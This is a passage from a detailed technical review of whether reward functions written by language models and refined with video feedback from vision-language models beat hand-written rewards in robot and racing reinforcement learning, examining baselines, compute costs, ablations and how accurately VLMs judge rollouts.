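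If a humanoid trained on a generated reward delivers the package more often than one trained on the benchmark's own reward, the generated reward may be better, but there are other possible explanations. The benchmark's reward may be a rough version that nobody tuned. The learning algorithm may suit one reward and not the other, as Booth and colleagues found when they changed a single setting. The search may have been lucky, or it may have trained 40 policies while only one was trained on the hand-written reward.

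A fair comparison would need:

- a hand-written reward of known quality, ideally one that has already trained a good policy;
- the same learning algorithm and amount of training for both rewards, with settings that don't favour either;
- several complete searches, and several training runs on each final reward;
- a final measure that neither the search nor the human designer optimised directly.

The quality of the hand-written rewards used for comparison is often unknown. Benchmark designers write rewards so that researchers can compare learning algorithms on the same tasks. A task that no algorithm can solve yet still serves this purpose, so designers have little reason to keep tuning its reward. A team that needs a working controller, by contrast, has to keep tuning the reward until the agent does its job. A search that beats a benchmark's reward can save someone the work of writing a usable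 one. Beating a tuned reward is harder because specialists have already corrected its obvious faults.

### Rewards that come with benchmarks

In 2023, Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with the official ones on 29 simulated tasks. The researchers who designed the tasks had written the official rewards. Nine tasks came from the IsaacGym simulator and covered robots from quadrupeds to drones, and 20 involved a pair of robot hands. The team used each final reward to train five policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The benchmarks' designers had tuned the PPO settings for the official rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage.

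Eureka's rewards matched or beat the official ones on all nine IsaacGym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks. That is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%, so the well-known claim that Eureka outperforms human experts on 83% of tasks appears to count ties as wins.

Ma and colleagues also report an average normalised improvement of 52%. For the IsaacGym tasks, they put different scales on a common footing with this formula:

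```
normalised score = (method − sparse) / |human − sparse|
```

Each name stands for the benchmark score of policies trained on that reward, and the "sparse" reward is the benchmark score itself. A small denominator can produce a very large score, as with the cabinet drawer in RF-Agent's tests, so the number of tasks won is a safer guide than the average.

The comparison's main weakness is that Eureka chose its rewards using the same score it then used to compare them with hand-written ones. Training with each final reward five times guards against a lucky run, but it doesn't remove this advantage. Eureka also kept only the best reward from five searches per task, so the results are weak evidence of how well a single search would do.

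Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2026 with RDA. They trained every policy with SAC, another standard algorithm, and used three random seeds per task. Eureka also ran on GPT-5, with the same instructions and search budget.

| Reward | ManiSkill success | ManiSkill instruction-following | HumanoidBench success | HumanoidBench instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
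| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | slightly above 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Hand-written, dense | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Hand-written, sparse | 0.17 | 0.28 | – | – |

The ManiSkill columns are averages over 12 tabletop tasks, and the HumanoidBench columns are averages over four humanoid tasks.

On the tabletop tasks, the rewards found by RDA and Eureka both did better than the dense hand-written ones, by a margin equivalent to solving about two more tasks out of 12. Numerical feedback was nearly enough here, since Eureka came within 0.03 of RDA's success rate.

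RDA's small overall lead in success may come entirely from the charger task, a difficult insertion task that no other method solved. If RDA succeeded there every time and Eureka never did, we can calculate from the averages that Eureka was ahead on the other 11 tasks, with a success rate of about 0.95 compared with about 0.89 for RDA.

On the four humanoid tasks, the generated rewards achieved an average success rate of 0.42, about five times the 0.08 of the hand-written ones, but most of these tasks remained unsolved. In the run that Lee and colleagues describe in detail, RDA's humanoid delivered the package every time. If that run was typical, the other three tasks averaged only about 0.23. With three seeds per task, each average also covers only 12 trained policies. If each policy either always or never succeeds, five succeeded with the generated rewards and one with the hand-written ones.

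Task success is a fairer measure of the hand-written rewards than instruction-following. Lee and colleagues added the instructions after HumanoidBench's rewards were written, so its designers had no reason to include a term for a gentle push. RDA started with the instruction and selected its rewards using a VLM's rating of how well the robot followed it.

For the package task alone, Lee and colleagues report instruction-following scores of 0.68 for RDA, 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the hand-written reward. The lowest possible score is 0.2, so the 0.08 must be an error or come from a different scale.

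### How strong is the humanoid baseline?

The hand-written rewards for the humanoid tasks were weak baselines, as their designers' own results had already shown. When *HumanoidBench* introduced the tasks in 2024, it tested four learning algorithms on them, including SAC, and ran each for about 48 hours. All four fell below the success threshold on most tasks.

The benchmark's designers attributed the difficulty more to the robot than to the rewards. With two dexterous hands, the humanoid has 61 controls, and the policy receives 151 numbers describing the robot's joints and movement. The hands hardly matter for walking, but the algorithms did not learn to ignore them. Even simple walking took many training steps.

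A low score in Lee and colleagues' experiment could therefore mean that the reward is poor, that the robot is hard to control, or that 10 million steps are too few. The generated rewards scored higher with the same algorithm and the same robot, so changing the reward made a difference.

The size of the difference is less clear, because the policies may not have had equal training. With warm starts, RDA's final policy can build on up to 50 million steps. Lee and colleagues say that the baselines used the same number of environment steps as RDA, but this could mean the 10 million steps of one candidate or the 50 million of the whole chain. If it means 10 million, some of RDA's advantage may come from longer training. Training a policy on the hand-written reward for 50 million steps would show how large the difference is when training is equal.

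The learning algorithm may also give the generated rewards an advantage. RDA and Eureka kept whichever rewards worked best with this version of SAC and its settings, but nobody tuned the hand-written rewards for it. In Eureka's original experiments, the PPO settings suited the official hand-written rewards, so its result on 29 tasks is better evidence than the larger gap on HumanoidBench.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the biggest comparison of search methods, repeats a claim from earlier work that generated rewards typically far surpass human-written ones. Its own comparison doesn't include policies trained on the hand-written reference rewards, so it can rank the search methods against each other but can't show whether any of them beats the hand-written rewards.

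### Ten searches against GT Sophy

GT Sophy is a racing agent from Sony that outraced top human players of Gran Turismo. Reinforcement learning experts and game designers spent a long time developing its reward. Its eight terms cover progress along the track, leaving the course, hitting walls, passing other cars, steering smoothly and colliding. One of the collision terms uses an estimate of which driver was at fault.

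Ma and colleagues compared their Gran Turismo system with this reward. They gave the language model the deliberately vague goal of winning races, obeying the usual rules of motorsport and showing good sportsmanship. They ran ten searches of four iterations each, with one of the researchers writing the feedback. They then trained three final agents on each search's reward for the full 1,500 epochs. The learning algorithm and most of its settings came from Sophy.

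For the evaluation, each agent started last in a four-lap race against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. The researchers recorded 100 races and kept the middle half by performance. Finishing position alone would reward an agent that pushed other cars aside or took illegal shortcuts, so they also measured how long each agent spent touching other cars and how long it spent off the course.

Ma and colleagues trained five Sophy agents and set the limit for each of these two measures at the highest value among the five. An agent that exceeded either limit counted as finishing last. This favours Sophy, as they acknowledge, because the five agents that define the limits can't exceed them. A sixth agent trained in the same way would have a one-in-six chance of exceeding the collision limit, and its chance of exceeding at least one of the two limits would be between one in six and one in three.

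| | Searches within both limits | Searches better than Sophy | Best agent's average distance behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| One reward per iteration | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| GT Sophy | – | – | 318 m |
| Human expert | – | – | 549 m |

The human expert had played the series for over 25 years and regularly ranked in the top 5% of players.

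A single search would probably not beat Sophy's reward, since seven of the ten searches didn't. Someone with the resources to run several searches and test the final agents would have a good chance of finding a reward that beats it. The distances in the last column make the generated rewards look better than they usually are, because each is the best result from ten searches.

This is still the most convincing comparison with a hand-written reward. Specialists had refined the baseline reward until it produced a champion-level agent, and the algorithm's settings suited that reward. The search relied on a VLM's preferences and a person's comments, and never used the finishing positions that decided the result. Ten searches are also enough to see how much the outcome varies. Without the person's comments, though, only one of ten searches beat Sophy. All the races used one track and one car,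 so a reward that did well there might do worse with other tracks or cars.

Some behaviours have no expert reward to beat. Ma and colleagues also asked their system for an agent that races in reverse and one that drifts as much as possible, which nobody had attempted in this game with reinforcement learning. One search was enough for each, as judged by eye. A team that needs a new behaviour has more to gain from a search than a team that already has Sophy's reward.

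### Muscles and a real robot

MoVLR also beat hand-written rewards on most of its tasks. Soedarmadji and colleagues tested it on simulated muscle-driven bodies, using a planner that works out movements afresh instead of training a policy. The hand-written rewards came from the paper that introduced the planner, by some of the same researchers, so those rewards probably suited the planner well.

MoVLR's rewards beat the hand-written ones in every case except walking with a simulated ostrich, although the paper concludes that MoVLR "consistently outperforms" human designs. The researchers measured walking by the distance covered in ten seconds. MoVLR's rewards produced the longest walks on flat, sloped and rough ground, but did slightly worse than the hand-written reward with the ostrich. In pouring from a bottle and turning a cube, MoVLR placed and oriented the object more accurately than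 every other method, including the hand-written reward.

Distance is a crude measure for a system meant to produce natural movement, because a slower walk can look better. It also doesn't reflect other uses of the generated rewards. A reward developed for walking on flat ground made the body turn left, which the hand-written rewards had failed to do. The bottle-pouring reward also worked when the researchers used it to train a policy with reinforcement learning, which suggests that it didn't depend entirely on the planner.

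Sadikoglu and colleagues tested one of ROOT's rewards on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. They used the reward to train a policy in simulation to trot, a gait in which diagonally opposite legs move together, then ran the policy on the real robot without further training. The comparison included the manufacturer's controller, which plans movements using a model of the robot, and a policy trained on a hand-engineered locomotion reward. Each controller had seven or eight trials.

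ROOT's policy had the most regular stepping rhythm of the three and the most consistent timing between diagonal legs. It also moved more smoothly than the manufacturer's controller, though that controller's diagonal legs came closer to landing at the same time. None of the seven measurements covers speed or falls.

The smoothness result may partly come from slower steps. ROOT's policy stepped less often than the other two controllers. One of the smoothness measures is jerk, the rate at which a joint's acceleration changes. For a joint swinging back and forth by a fixed amount, jerk grows with the cube of the frequency:

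```
angle = A · sin(2πft)      →      largest jerk = A · (2πf)³

10% lower f:   0.9³ = 0.73,  so 27% less jerk
```

The hand-engineered reward may also have had a different aim. Sadikoglu and colleagues describe it as a reward for locomotion, while ROOT's search was specifically for a trot, and several of the measurements concern the quality of a trot. The generated reward was also partly designed by people. For this simulator, ROOT's prompt requires terms for the body's orientation and height, each foot's time in the air, the timing of foot contacts and the sideways spacing of the feet, and the search worked out the rest.

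The experiment shows that a policy trained on a generated reward can keep a real robot trotting steadily, but it is weak evidence that the reward is better than a hand-engineered one.

### Who paid for the search?

Finding a generated reward takes many training runs, compared with one for using a hand-written reward. The table shows what a complete search for one task requires. The Gran Turismo figure excludes the final training.

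| Search | Rewards tested | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, 2023 | Up to 400 | – |
| RDA, tabletop task | 20 | 20–40 GPU-hours |
| RDA, humanoid task | 40 | 240–360 GPU-hours |
| Gran Turismo | 20 | About 40 days on one GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles |
| MoVLR | Up to 15 | Up to two hours |

MoVLR is quick because its planner takes five or six minutes for each reward and needs no training. Searches also use language models heavily. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used 2.2 billion tokens (the word fragments that these models process) across about 1,500 runs. Each run averaged about 1.5 million tokens and 130 model calls.

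The number of attempts affects the comparison as well as the bill. Imagine that people and language models write equally good rewards, with the same variation in quality, and that the search can always identify its best one. A single hand-written reward competes against the best of 40 generated ones. It would be the best of the 41 only once in 41 comparisons:

```
chance that the search wins = 40/41   = 98%      with 40 candidates
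                            = 400/401 = 99.8%    with 400 candidates
```

Eureka's 83% is good evidence for the whole procedure of writing, testing and selecting rewards, but it doesn't show that GPT-4's individual rewards were better than the experts'. A search could produce the better reward in almost every comparison even if the language model were no better than a person at writing rewards.

A hand-written reward is seldom a single attempt either. Its designer has usually tried and rejected several versions, and this work goes unreported. Ma and colleagues mention "countless hours" of expert design in racing but give no figure, so we can't tell whether 40 days of computing cost less than designing Sophy's reward.

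A more informative baseline would also search over versions of the hand-written reward, which none of the comparisons above did. For the package task, a program could vary the weights of the benchmark's reward, train 40 policies and keep the one that succeeds most often. If a generated reward still did better, the advantage would have to come from its structure or from the language model's revisions.

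The imbalance matters less to someone who needs a working policy. If 300 GPU-hours cost less than a specialist's time, the search is worth running, even if an equally large search over weights might have done as well.

### Do searches rediscover the hand-written reward?

A generated reward could beat a hand-written one by correcting its flaws or by taking a different approach. Comparing the code doesn't show which, because two rewards can look different and favour the same behaviour. A better guide is the distance between the generated and reference rewards, which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* calculates using a measure called EPIC.

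The calculation starts with a sample of transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. Both rewards score every transition. EPIC then adjusts the scores to remove potential-based shaping, which doesn't change the best policy:

```
C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′)
              + E[ γ·R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ·R(S, A, S′) ]

distance    = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )
```

Here A is a random action, S and S′ are random states, and E is the average over them. If R includes a shaping bonus γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the terms in the second line cancel it exactly. ρ is the correlation between the two rewards' adjusted scores. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling every reward leaves the distance unchanged. The distance is 0 when the correlation is 1, 0.71 when it is 0, and 1 when it is −1.

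For example, doubling a reward for the package task and adding a shaping bonus for walking towards the box gives a new reward at distance 0 from the old one, because both lead to the same best policies.

The researchers ran four search methods ten times on each of 14 tasks. They measured the distance between the resulting rewards and a reference reward, using transitions from policies that could already do the task. A distance of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92, and 0.45 to a correlation of 0.6. On Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, the rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD were about 0.2 from the reference and those from the Gran Turismo method about 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On four MuJoCo control tasks, the generated rewards were between 0.3 and 0.45 away, compared with 0.74 for random ones.

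The generated rewards were thus fairly similar to the human ones, although the language model was not given the reference reward during the search. The simplest explanation is that some tasks have an obvious solution. Anyone writing a reward for picking up an object will probably include terms for reaching it, gripping it and moving it to the target.

The reference rewards may also have been in the model's training data, since the benchmarks are public. According to the study itself, some task information could have leaked this way. Leakage was less likely in Eureka's original test, because its two benchmarks appeared around or after GPT-4's training cutoff.

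Revision generally didn't bring the rewards closer to the human-written ones. Between the first and last iteration on Meta-World, the distance fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task and rose significantly in ten. On MuJoCo, only CARD's rewards moved closer, mainly because its first rewards for two tasks were almost as far from the human-written ones as random rewards were.

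Rewards closer to the reference didn't perform better either. The rank correlation between a reward's distance from the reference and its benchmark score was −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo, where a strong negative correlation would mean that closer rewards worked better. Correlations for individual tasks reached −0.4 and +0.4.

Part of the reason may be that EPIC ignores differences between rewards that affect learning. A sparse reward and the same reward with a helpful shaping bonus are at distance 0, but an untrained humanoid may learn from only one of them. The sampled transitions also come from competent policies, so the distance barely reflects how a reward scores an untrained policy's falls and stumbles. A search can therefore make a reward much easier to learn from without changing its distance from the reference.

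Ma and colleagues made a simpler comparison in Gran Turismo. They calculated the generated rewards and Sophy's reward on the same recorded laps and correlated the results. All 200 generated rewards they analysed had familiar terms for avoiding collisions, staying on the track and making progress, and 91% penalised jerky driving. The generated rewards still differed clearly from Sophy's even after the researchers adjusted the weights to match it as closely as possible.

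The correlation between a reward's similarity to Sophy's and its agent's finishing place was −0.177. Places are numbered from 0 for the best, so agents with more Sophy-like rewards tended to finish very slightly better. Similarity accounts for about 3% of the variation in places (0.177² = 0.03). These agents had trained for 300 epochs instead of 1,500, so the relationship might be different after full training.

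Another experiment shows that even a small difference between rewards can matter a lot. Ma and colleagues took the final rewards from two weak searches and adjusted their weights until they correlated almost perfectly with the best generated reward on the recorded laps. When they retrained agents with the adjusted rewards, one reward gave better results than before. With the other, agents finished in better positions but collided more often, and they still did worse than agents trained with the best reward.

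## Does seeing the rollout improve the result?

Seeing the rollout probably improves the result, but few experiments isolate the effect of the video. RDA follows instructions better than Eureka on humanoid tasks, but it also starts from trained policies, divides the task into subtasks and has a model write an analysis of every rollout. A clean test would remove only the images. None of the reward-design experiments below does this, although one study of a humanoid's control programs comes close.

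### Adding RDA's parts one at a time

Lee and colleagues started with Eureka and added RDA's components in turn. They used two tasks, plugging in the charger and delivering the package, with three random seeds.

| System | Instruction-following score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| + warm start from the best earlier policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| + analysis of rollouts, including images | 0.82 | 0.83 |
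| + subtasks (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The rollout analysis brought by far the largest gain. These figures appear to be averages over the two tasks, and Eureka's success rate of 0.50 fits a system that always delivers the package and never plugs in the charger. If so, the later gains in success all came from the charger task, and the package humanoid improved only in how it made the delivery.

The final gain, from 0.83 to 1.00, may come from a single training run. Two tasks with three seeds each give six policies, and 0.83 is five out of six.

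The analysis step also changes more than the images. The judge reads the reward code and component values, and the reward-writing model receives a written diagnosis instead of Eureka's statistics. In the full system, and probably at this step, the VLM's rating replaces the success rate in choosing the best candidate. That alone could raise the instruction-following score, even if the diagnosis were useless, as long as one candidate happened to push the package instead of throwing it.

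A written analysis can also help without pictures. In *Iterative Policy Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis* (2026), a language model revised a control policy using either the full table of numbers from a rollout or a generated analysis of the rollout. Both versions reached high returns, but the return dropped to 415 at the second revision with the table and stayed above 839 throughout with the analysis. The analysis needed about a quarter of the input tokens. Without feedback, the return collapsed. Some of RDA's gain could therefore come from having a model interpret the numbers before another call rewrites the code.

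Lee and colleagues also varied the number of candidate rewards per iteration:

| Candidates per iteration | Policies trained in five iterations | Instruction-following score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 40 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Visual feedback did not make up for a small search in terms of success rate. With one candidate per iteration, RDA succeeded less often than Eureka did with its full budget (0.20 compared with 0.50), but it followed the instructions better (0.46 compared with 0.31), even though the VLM had only five policies to choose from. This is some evidence that the VLM's advice helps, in addition to its selection of policies, although this version of RDA also had subtasks, which may also have helped.

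### Changing only what the model sees

*HuGo* (Choi, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether the images help. Its language model writes a program rather than a reward. The program tells a humanoid where to walk, how high to hold its body and where to put its hands, and a separate trained controller moves the joints. The model then uses a rollout to revise the program, with no training between revisions. A new program replaces the old one only if it has a higher success rate, so the images can affect the proposed revisions but not the choice between programs.

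For each of four tasks, the researchers started from programs that almost always failed. They ran the revision loop five times with each kind of evidence. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Evidence given to the model | Narrow gates | Press button | Push box | Lift box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.25 |
| Numbers only | 47.0 | 53.2 | 19.6 | 1.4 | 30.3 |
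| Evenly spaced frames | 52.4 | 55.4 | 1.8 | 13.0 | 30.6 |
| Selected keyframes | 56.6 | 45.6 | 5.4 | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| Both kinds of frame | 56.8 | 75.8 | 42.4 | 35.6 | 52.6 |

Numerical feedback alone raised the average from almost zero to 30%. Neither kind of frame did much better by itself, but using both kinds together raised the average to 53%.

The language model finds the keyframes by writing a short program that searches the numerical record for events, such as the moment when a hand is closest to the box. The keyframes show how the body was positioned at those moments, and evenly spaced frames bring the total to ten. This result matters for RDA because the version in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives its judge only evenly spaced frames.

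The results varied widely from run to run. Both kinds of frame beat numbers alone by 22 points, with a standard error of about 10 points if the runs are independent. The lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The benefit also depends on what the numerical data omits. Choi and colleagues recorded the positions of the robot's base, hands and objects, but not its full posture. A picture would clearly show a humanoid leaning off balance as it reached for the button, but their data would not. Recording every joint angle as well might have closed part of the gap.

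The model can detect a failure without identifying its cause. With a less accurate controller, the humanoid's arms swept against the box as they moved into position and knocked it off its stand. The model detected that the box fell but did not attribute the fall to the path of the arms, so its revisions never corrected the path. When the researchers added a short hint about the geometry, success rose from 24.9% to 72.3% for the best of ten programs.

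### Does ROOT need the video or the memory?

Sadikoglu and colleagues first removed the history of earlier experiments from ROOT, and then the video feedback as well. They tested three gaits: a sideways crab crawl and a spider-like creep for a simulated four-legged "ant", and a canter for a simulated Unitree Go2.

The accuracy scores come from the simulator's data. For the ant, accuracy reflects how well the feet's ground contacts match the intended pattern. For the canter, it is the share of strides with the correct order of footfalls, reduced if the robot falls early. A panel of three VLMs also rated how well each policy followed the instruction on a scale of 1 to 5.

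| Version | Crab crawl | Spider creep | Canter | Average accuracy | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ROOT | 47.7% | 35.5% | 70.5% | 51.2% | 3.98 |
| No history | 3.0% | 9.6% | 19.6% | 10.7% | 2.80 |
| No history or video | 1.0% | 3.4% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 1.84 |

Removing the history lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points, and removing the video as well lowered it by another nine. About two-thirds of that second drop came from the canter. On the crab crawl, the search had already failed when only the history was removed.

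ROOT's history contains the critiques of all earlier videos, so removing it also removes most of the visual evidence the search has collected. The figures therefore don't show that the history matters more than the visual feedback. The researchers never removed the video alone. A search with a full history of code and measurements might do nearly as well as the complete system, or it might fail as badly as the others.

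Sadikoglu and colleagues calculate the spread for each accuracy figure from three evaluation runs of the one policy that the search selected. The canter without history scored 19.63% ± 0.35. This small spread means that the policy behaved consistently, but it doesn't measure whether a second search would find one as good. Single searches can differ greatly even without video. Text2Reward, an earlier method that writes reward code without a VLM, scored 67.8% on the canter and 65.2% on the crab crawl, where it beat the full version of ROOT. Eureka scored 0.8% and 1.8% on the same tasks. Because methods that use no video differ this much, one search per version is weak evidence about what the video contributes.

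Studies of other systems leave the same question open. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues found that one round of feedback from a video model improved success rates in a moon-landing game by 18.33% on average, over ten runs. But they compared the revised reward with the first draft, so a revision based only on training statistics might have helped just as much.

In *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined video feedback with a graph of the stages in a task. Success rates barely improved when they removed the graph, but they did not test the system without the video. Performance on a drawer-opening task declined late in training, and they suspected that the VLM had misread the rollouts. Soedarmadji and colleagues found that simulated bodies walked further with MoVLR than with Eureka, which receives no video. The two systems also search differently, so the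 video may not be the reason.

### The price of doing without a benchmark score

A VLM can advise on how to revise a reward, choose between candidates, or do both. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* isolates the choice between candidates by comparing two methods that differ only in how they rank them. ERA-U uses the VLM's rating, while ERA-S uses the reference reward, except on Meta-World, where it uses the success check. Both keep the VLM's feedback on each subtask.

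The shared recipe adds five things to RDA:

- The language model explains its design before writing the code.
- The system keeps the best checkpoint from each training run.
- The judge scores on a continuous scale, and does so twice.
- The judge receives the simulator's state as well as the frames.
- The search keeps its current best reward until a new one beats it.

The researchers developed this recipe by trying 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks that the published methods had not fully solved. Each configuration ranked its candidates using only the VLM, so ERA-U needs no benchmark score to run, but the researchers did use the true success rate to compare configurations.

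The last configuration beat RDA's success rate by 0.21, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.32. RDA trained the same number of policies, so the lead doesn't come from training more of them. Better vision probably doesn't explain most of the lead either. An earlier configuration in the same line of development was only 0.01 ahead of RDA. The final step changed which saved policy the system evaluated, turned off early stopping and roughly tripled the amount of training, none of which affects the judge's visual input.

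Picking the best of 24 configurations tends to exaggerate its lead, so the results on other tasks are more informative. For the overall ranking, the researchers compared every run of one method with every run of another across all 21 tasks, and the run with the higher benchmark score won. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second, and this order held when they left out the seven tasks used at any point in development. ERA-S was clearly ahead of REvolve, the best published method, and ERA-U was clearly ahead of RDA. The study doesn't claim a clear lead for ERA-U over REvolve.

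Doing without the benchmark's own measure therefore made results modestly worse. Leaving aside a task that every method solved, ERA-S had the best average on nine of 20 tasks and ERA-U on three, and they tied on one. But ERA-U ranked above Eureka, RF-Agent and R\*, which all used the benchmark's measure to choose their rewards, so a good search procedure helped more than access to that measure in this comparison.

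The ranking is based on the number of wins, not their size, so it can't show how large this gap is in success rate. The true gap could also be larger, because the researchers tuned the recipe for the VLM's ratings and then used it unchanged for ERA-S. However, the final measure favours ERA-S, because on Meta-World it selects rewards using the same success check that is used to compare the methods. If the goal were a gentle push, a search that selects by success rate could lose its advantage.

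The comparison can't show whether watching the rollouts helps, since both methods do it. But it suggests that it makes sense for a designer with a reliable success check to use the check to pick the winner and the VLM for advice. *HuGo* divides the work in the same way.

### When are numbers enough?

Video added little when the reward code already measured progress on the task. On the 12 tabletop tasks, Eureka came close to RDA's success rate, and Lee and colleagues concluded that coarse reward statistics are enough for such short tasks. The distance from a gripper to a cube, for example, largely shows how well the robot is doing. The charger task was the exception, although the reward values helped with the diagnosis there too.

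The same pattern appears in ROOT's tests. One task was to make a simulated cheetah run as fast as possible, and the simulator measures speed directly. Text2Reward scored 7.08 and ROOT scored 6.99 on a measure that combines speed and survival. A trot also has a simple rule for which legs move together, and Eureka's trot received the same VLM rating as ROOT's (4.67 out of 5), though ROOT's was more accurate by the simulator's measure. For the canter, which has three beats and a different role for each hind leg, ROOT's rating was 3.61 and Eureka's was 2.78. Results differ from one search to the next, so the pattern is only suggestive.

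*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices and found no clear benefit from adding an analysis of the policy's behaviour to the prompt. As with the subtask lists, though, the test compared only benchmark scores, so it would have missed subtler effects.

Text can also be easier for a model to use than a picture of the same event. *VisGym* (2026) tested VLMs on puzzles, including mazes, in which the model normally received a text message when a move failed, for instance because it hit a wall. Without these messages, the models had to identify failed moves from the images, and every model's average performance fell.

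RDA gave inconsistent results on the care tasks in Assistax, where success depends partly on contact force, which cameras don't record. The researchers who compared the methods suggest that such tasks are hard to judge by eye, but they did not test this explanation. RDA's results on HumanoidBench were also inconsistent.

ERA-U's judge receives the simulator's state, which could supply some of the missing information. The researchers did not test ERA-U without the state data, so the data's contribution on Assistax is unknown.

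## How accurate is the VLM's judgement?

In the most direct comparison with people, a VLM agreed with human judges almost as often as the judges agreed with each other, but only when it received measurements as well as video. From video alone, VLMs often misjudge contact, speed and the timing of a robot's steps. The tests below cover models from Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in 2024, to Claude Opus 5 in October 2026, so the older results may understate what current models can do.

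### Agreement with people who know the game

In their Gran Turismo study (November 2025), Ma and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's choices with those of ten people who knew the game. They took ten iterations from their searches, with five trained agents in each, which gave 100 pairs. Each person watched videos of 20 to 30 pairs and chose the better agent in each. At least two people judged every pair.

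| Judge | Agreement with the human judges |
|---|---|
| Another person, from video | 78.5% |
| GPT-4.1, video and game data | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1, game data only | 71.5% |
| GPT-4.1, video only | 63.0% |

Random guessing would give 50%. Most of GPT-4.1's accuracy came from the game data, such as the cars' positions and speeds. Agreement fell by 11 points without that data. Adding the video raised agreement by less than three points, which is less convincing because the margin of error with only 100 pairs is larger than that.

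Ma and colleagues treat the human figure of 78.5% as an upper bound, but a very good judge could exceed it, because two people disagree whenever one of them is wrong. Suppose every pair has a right answer, each person finds it with probability p, the VLM finds it with probability q, and their mistakes are independent:

```
two people agree:            p² + (1 − p)²          = 0.785   →   p = 0.88
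a person and the VLM agree:  p·q + (1 − p)·(1 − q)  = 0.741   →   q = 0.82
```

On these assumptions, people are right about 88% of the time, so a perfect judge would agree with them about 88% of the time. GPT-4.1 is right about 82% of the time, or 67% from video alone. These estimates are rough because people may share mistakes and some pairs may have no right answer.

### Robots on video

If people can't tell from a video whether a robot has succeeded, a VLM probably can't either. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested whether people can, using 257 clips of trained policies. Two of the researchers rated how fully each policy completed its task, on a five-point scale, without knowing which method had produced it. They compared the ratings with the benchmark score for the same episode. The table shows the average rating and the average benchmark score, both on a scale from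 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Clips | Rank correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two low correlations seem to have different causes. On Assistax's care tasks, the raters were too generous. The arm reached the person and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched its target. On HumanoidBench, the benchmark itself is more doubtful, because its reward gives credit for upright, forward-moving behaviour that the raters didn't regard as walking or crawling.

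Both low figures are also uncertain. The 95% interval for Assistax runs from 0 to 0.76, and the HumanoidBench clips cover only two tasks.

The two raters agreed well on which clips were better. On the 24 clips that both rated for completion, their rank correlation was 0.83, although they gave the same score only 42% of the time.

The study also measured how far Claude Opus 5's ratings were from the benchmark score. Opus 5 was as accurate as the human raters on low-scoring policies and slightly more accurate on middling ones. On high-scoring policies, its average error rose to about 0.42, while the human raters' error stayed near 0.23. Ratings can't go above 1, so a policy that scores 0.8, for example, can be rated at most 0.2 too high. With an average error of 0.42, Opus 5 must often have rated good policies too low.

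This could limit an unsupervised search, which has to choose between increasingly good policies as it progresses, but only if the error varies from one good policy to another. If Opus 5 rated every good policy 0.4 too low, it would still rank them correctly.

### High ratings for the wrong gait

Sadikoglu and colleagues (October 2026) used a panel of three VLMs, Seed 2.1 Turbo, Gemma 4 31B and GLM-4.6V, to rate the gaits in their final evaluation of ROOT. The panel gave 3.94 out of 5 to a trot from LAPP, a method that learns a reward from a language model's preferences between recorded runs, but the trot's measured accuracy was 0%. A trot from another method, Language to Rewards, received 4.61 and had an accuracy of 9.8%.

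These ratings are not necessarily as wrong as they look. The accuracy of a trot combines four scores:

```
accuracy = 100% · survival · speed tracking · foot contacts · smoothness
```

The accuracy is the product of four values, so a zero for any one makes it zero, and 0.9 for all four gives only 66%. The panel rated posture and limb coordination but not speed, so a well-coordinated trot at the wrong speed could have a high rating and a very low accuracy.

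The canter is a better test of whether the panel could judge footfalls, because its accuracy depends only on their order and on survival.

| Method | Measured accuracy | Panel's rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| LAPP | 70.8% | 3.22 |
| ROOT | 70.5% | 3.61 |
| Text2Reward | 67.8% | 2.72 |
| CARD | 19.1% | 3.50 |
| Language to Rewards | 1.4% | 2.22 |
| Eureka | 0.8% | 2.78 |

The panel preferred CARD's canter to those from LAPP and Text2Reward, even though theirs were more than three times as accurate. It also rated Eureka's canter slightly above Text2Reward's. Half of each rating was for posture and style, so a robot could earn points for moving gracefully even if its footfalls were wrong. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that VLM scores alone can't establish that a gait is correctly coordinated.

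People can also notice things that the measured accuracy doesn't capture. Text2Reward's crab crawl had more accurate foot contacts than ROOT's, but the panel strongly preferred ROOT's (4.44 vs. 2.72), and people also preferred ROOT's to the other methods' crawls taken together.

### What the pictures leave out

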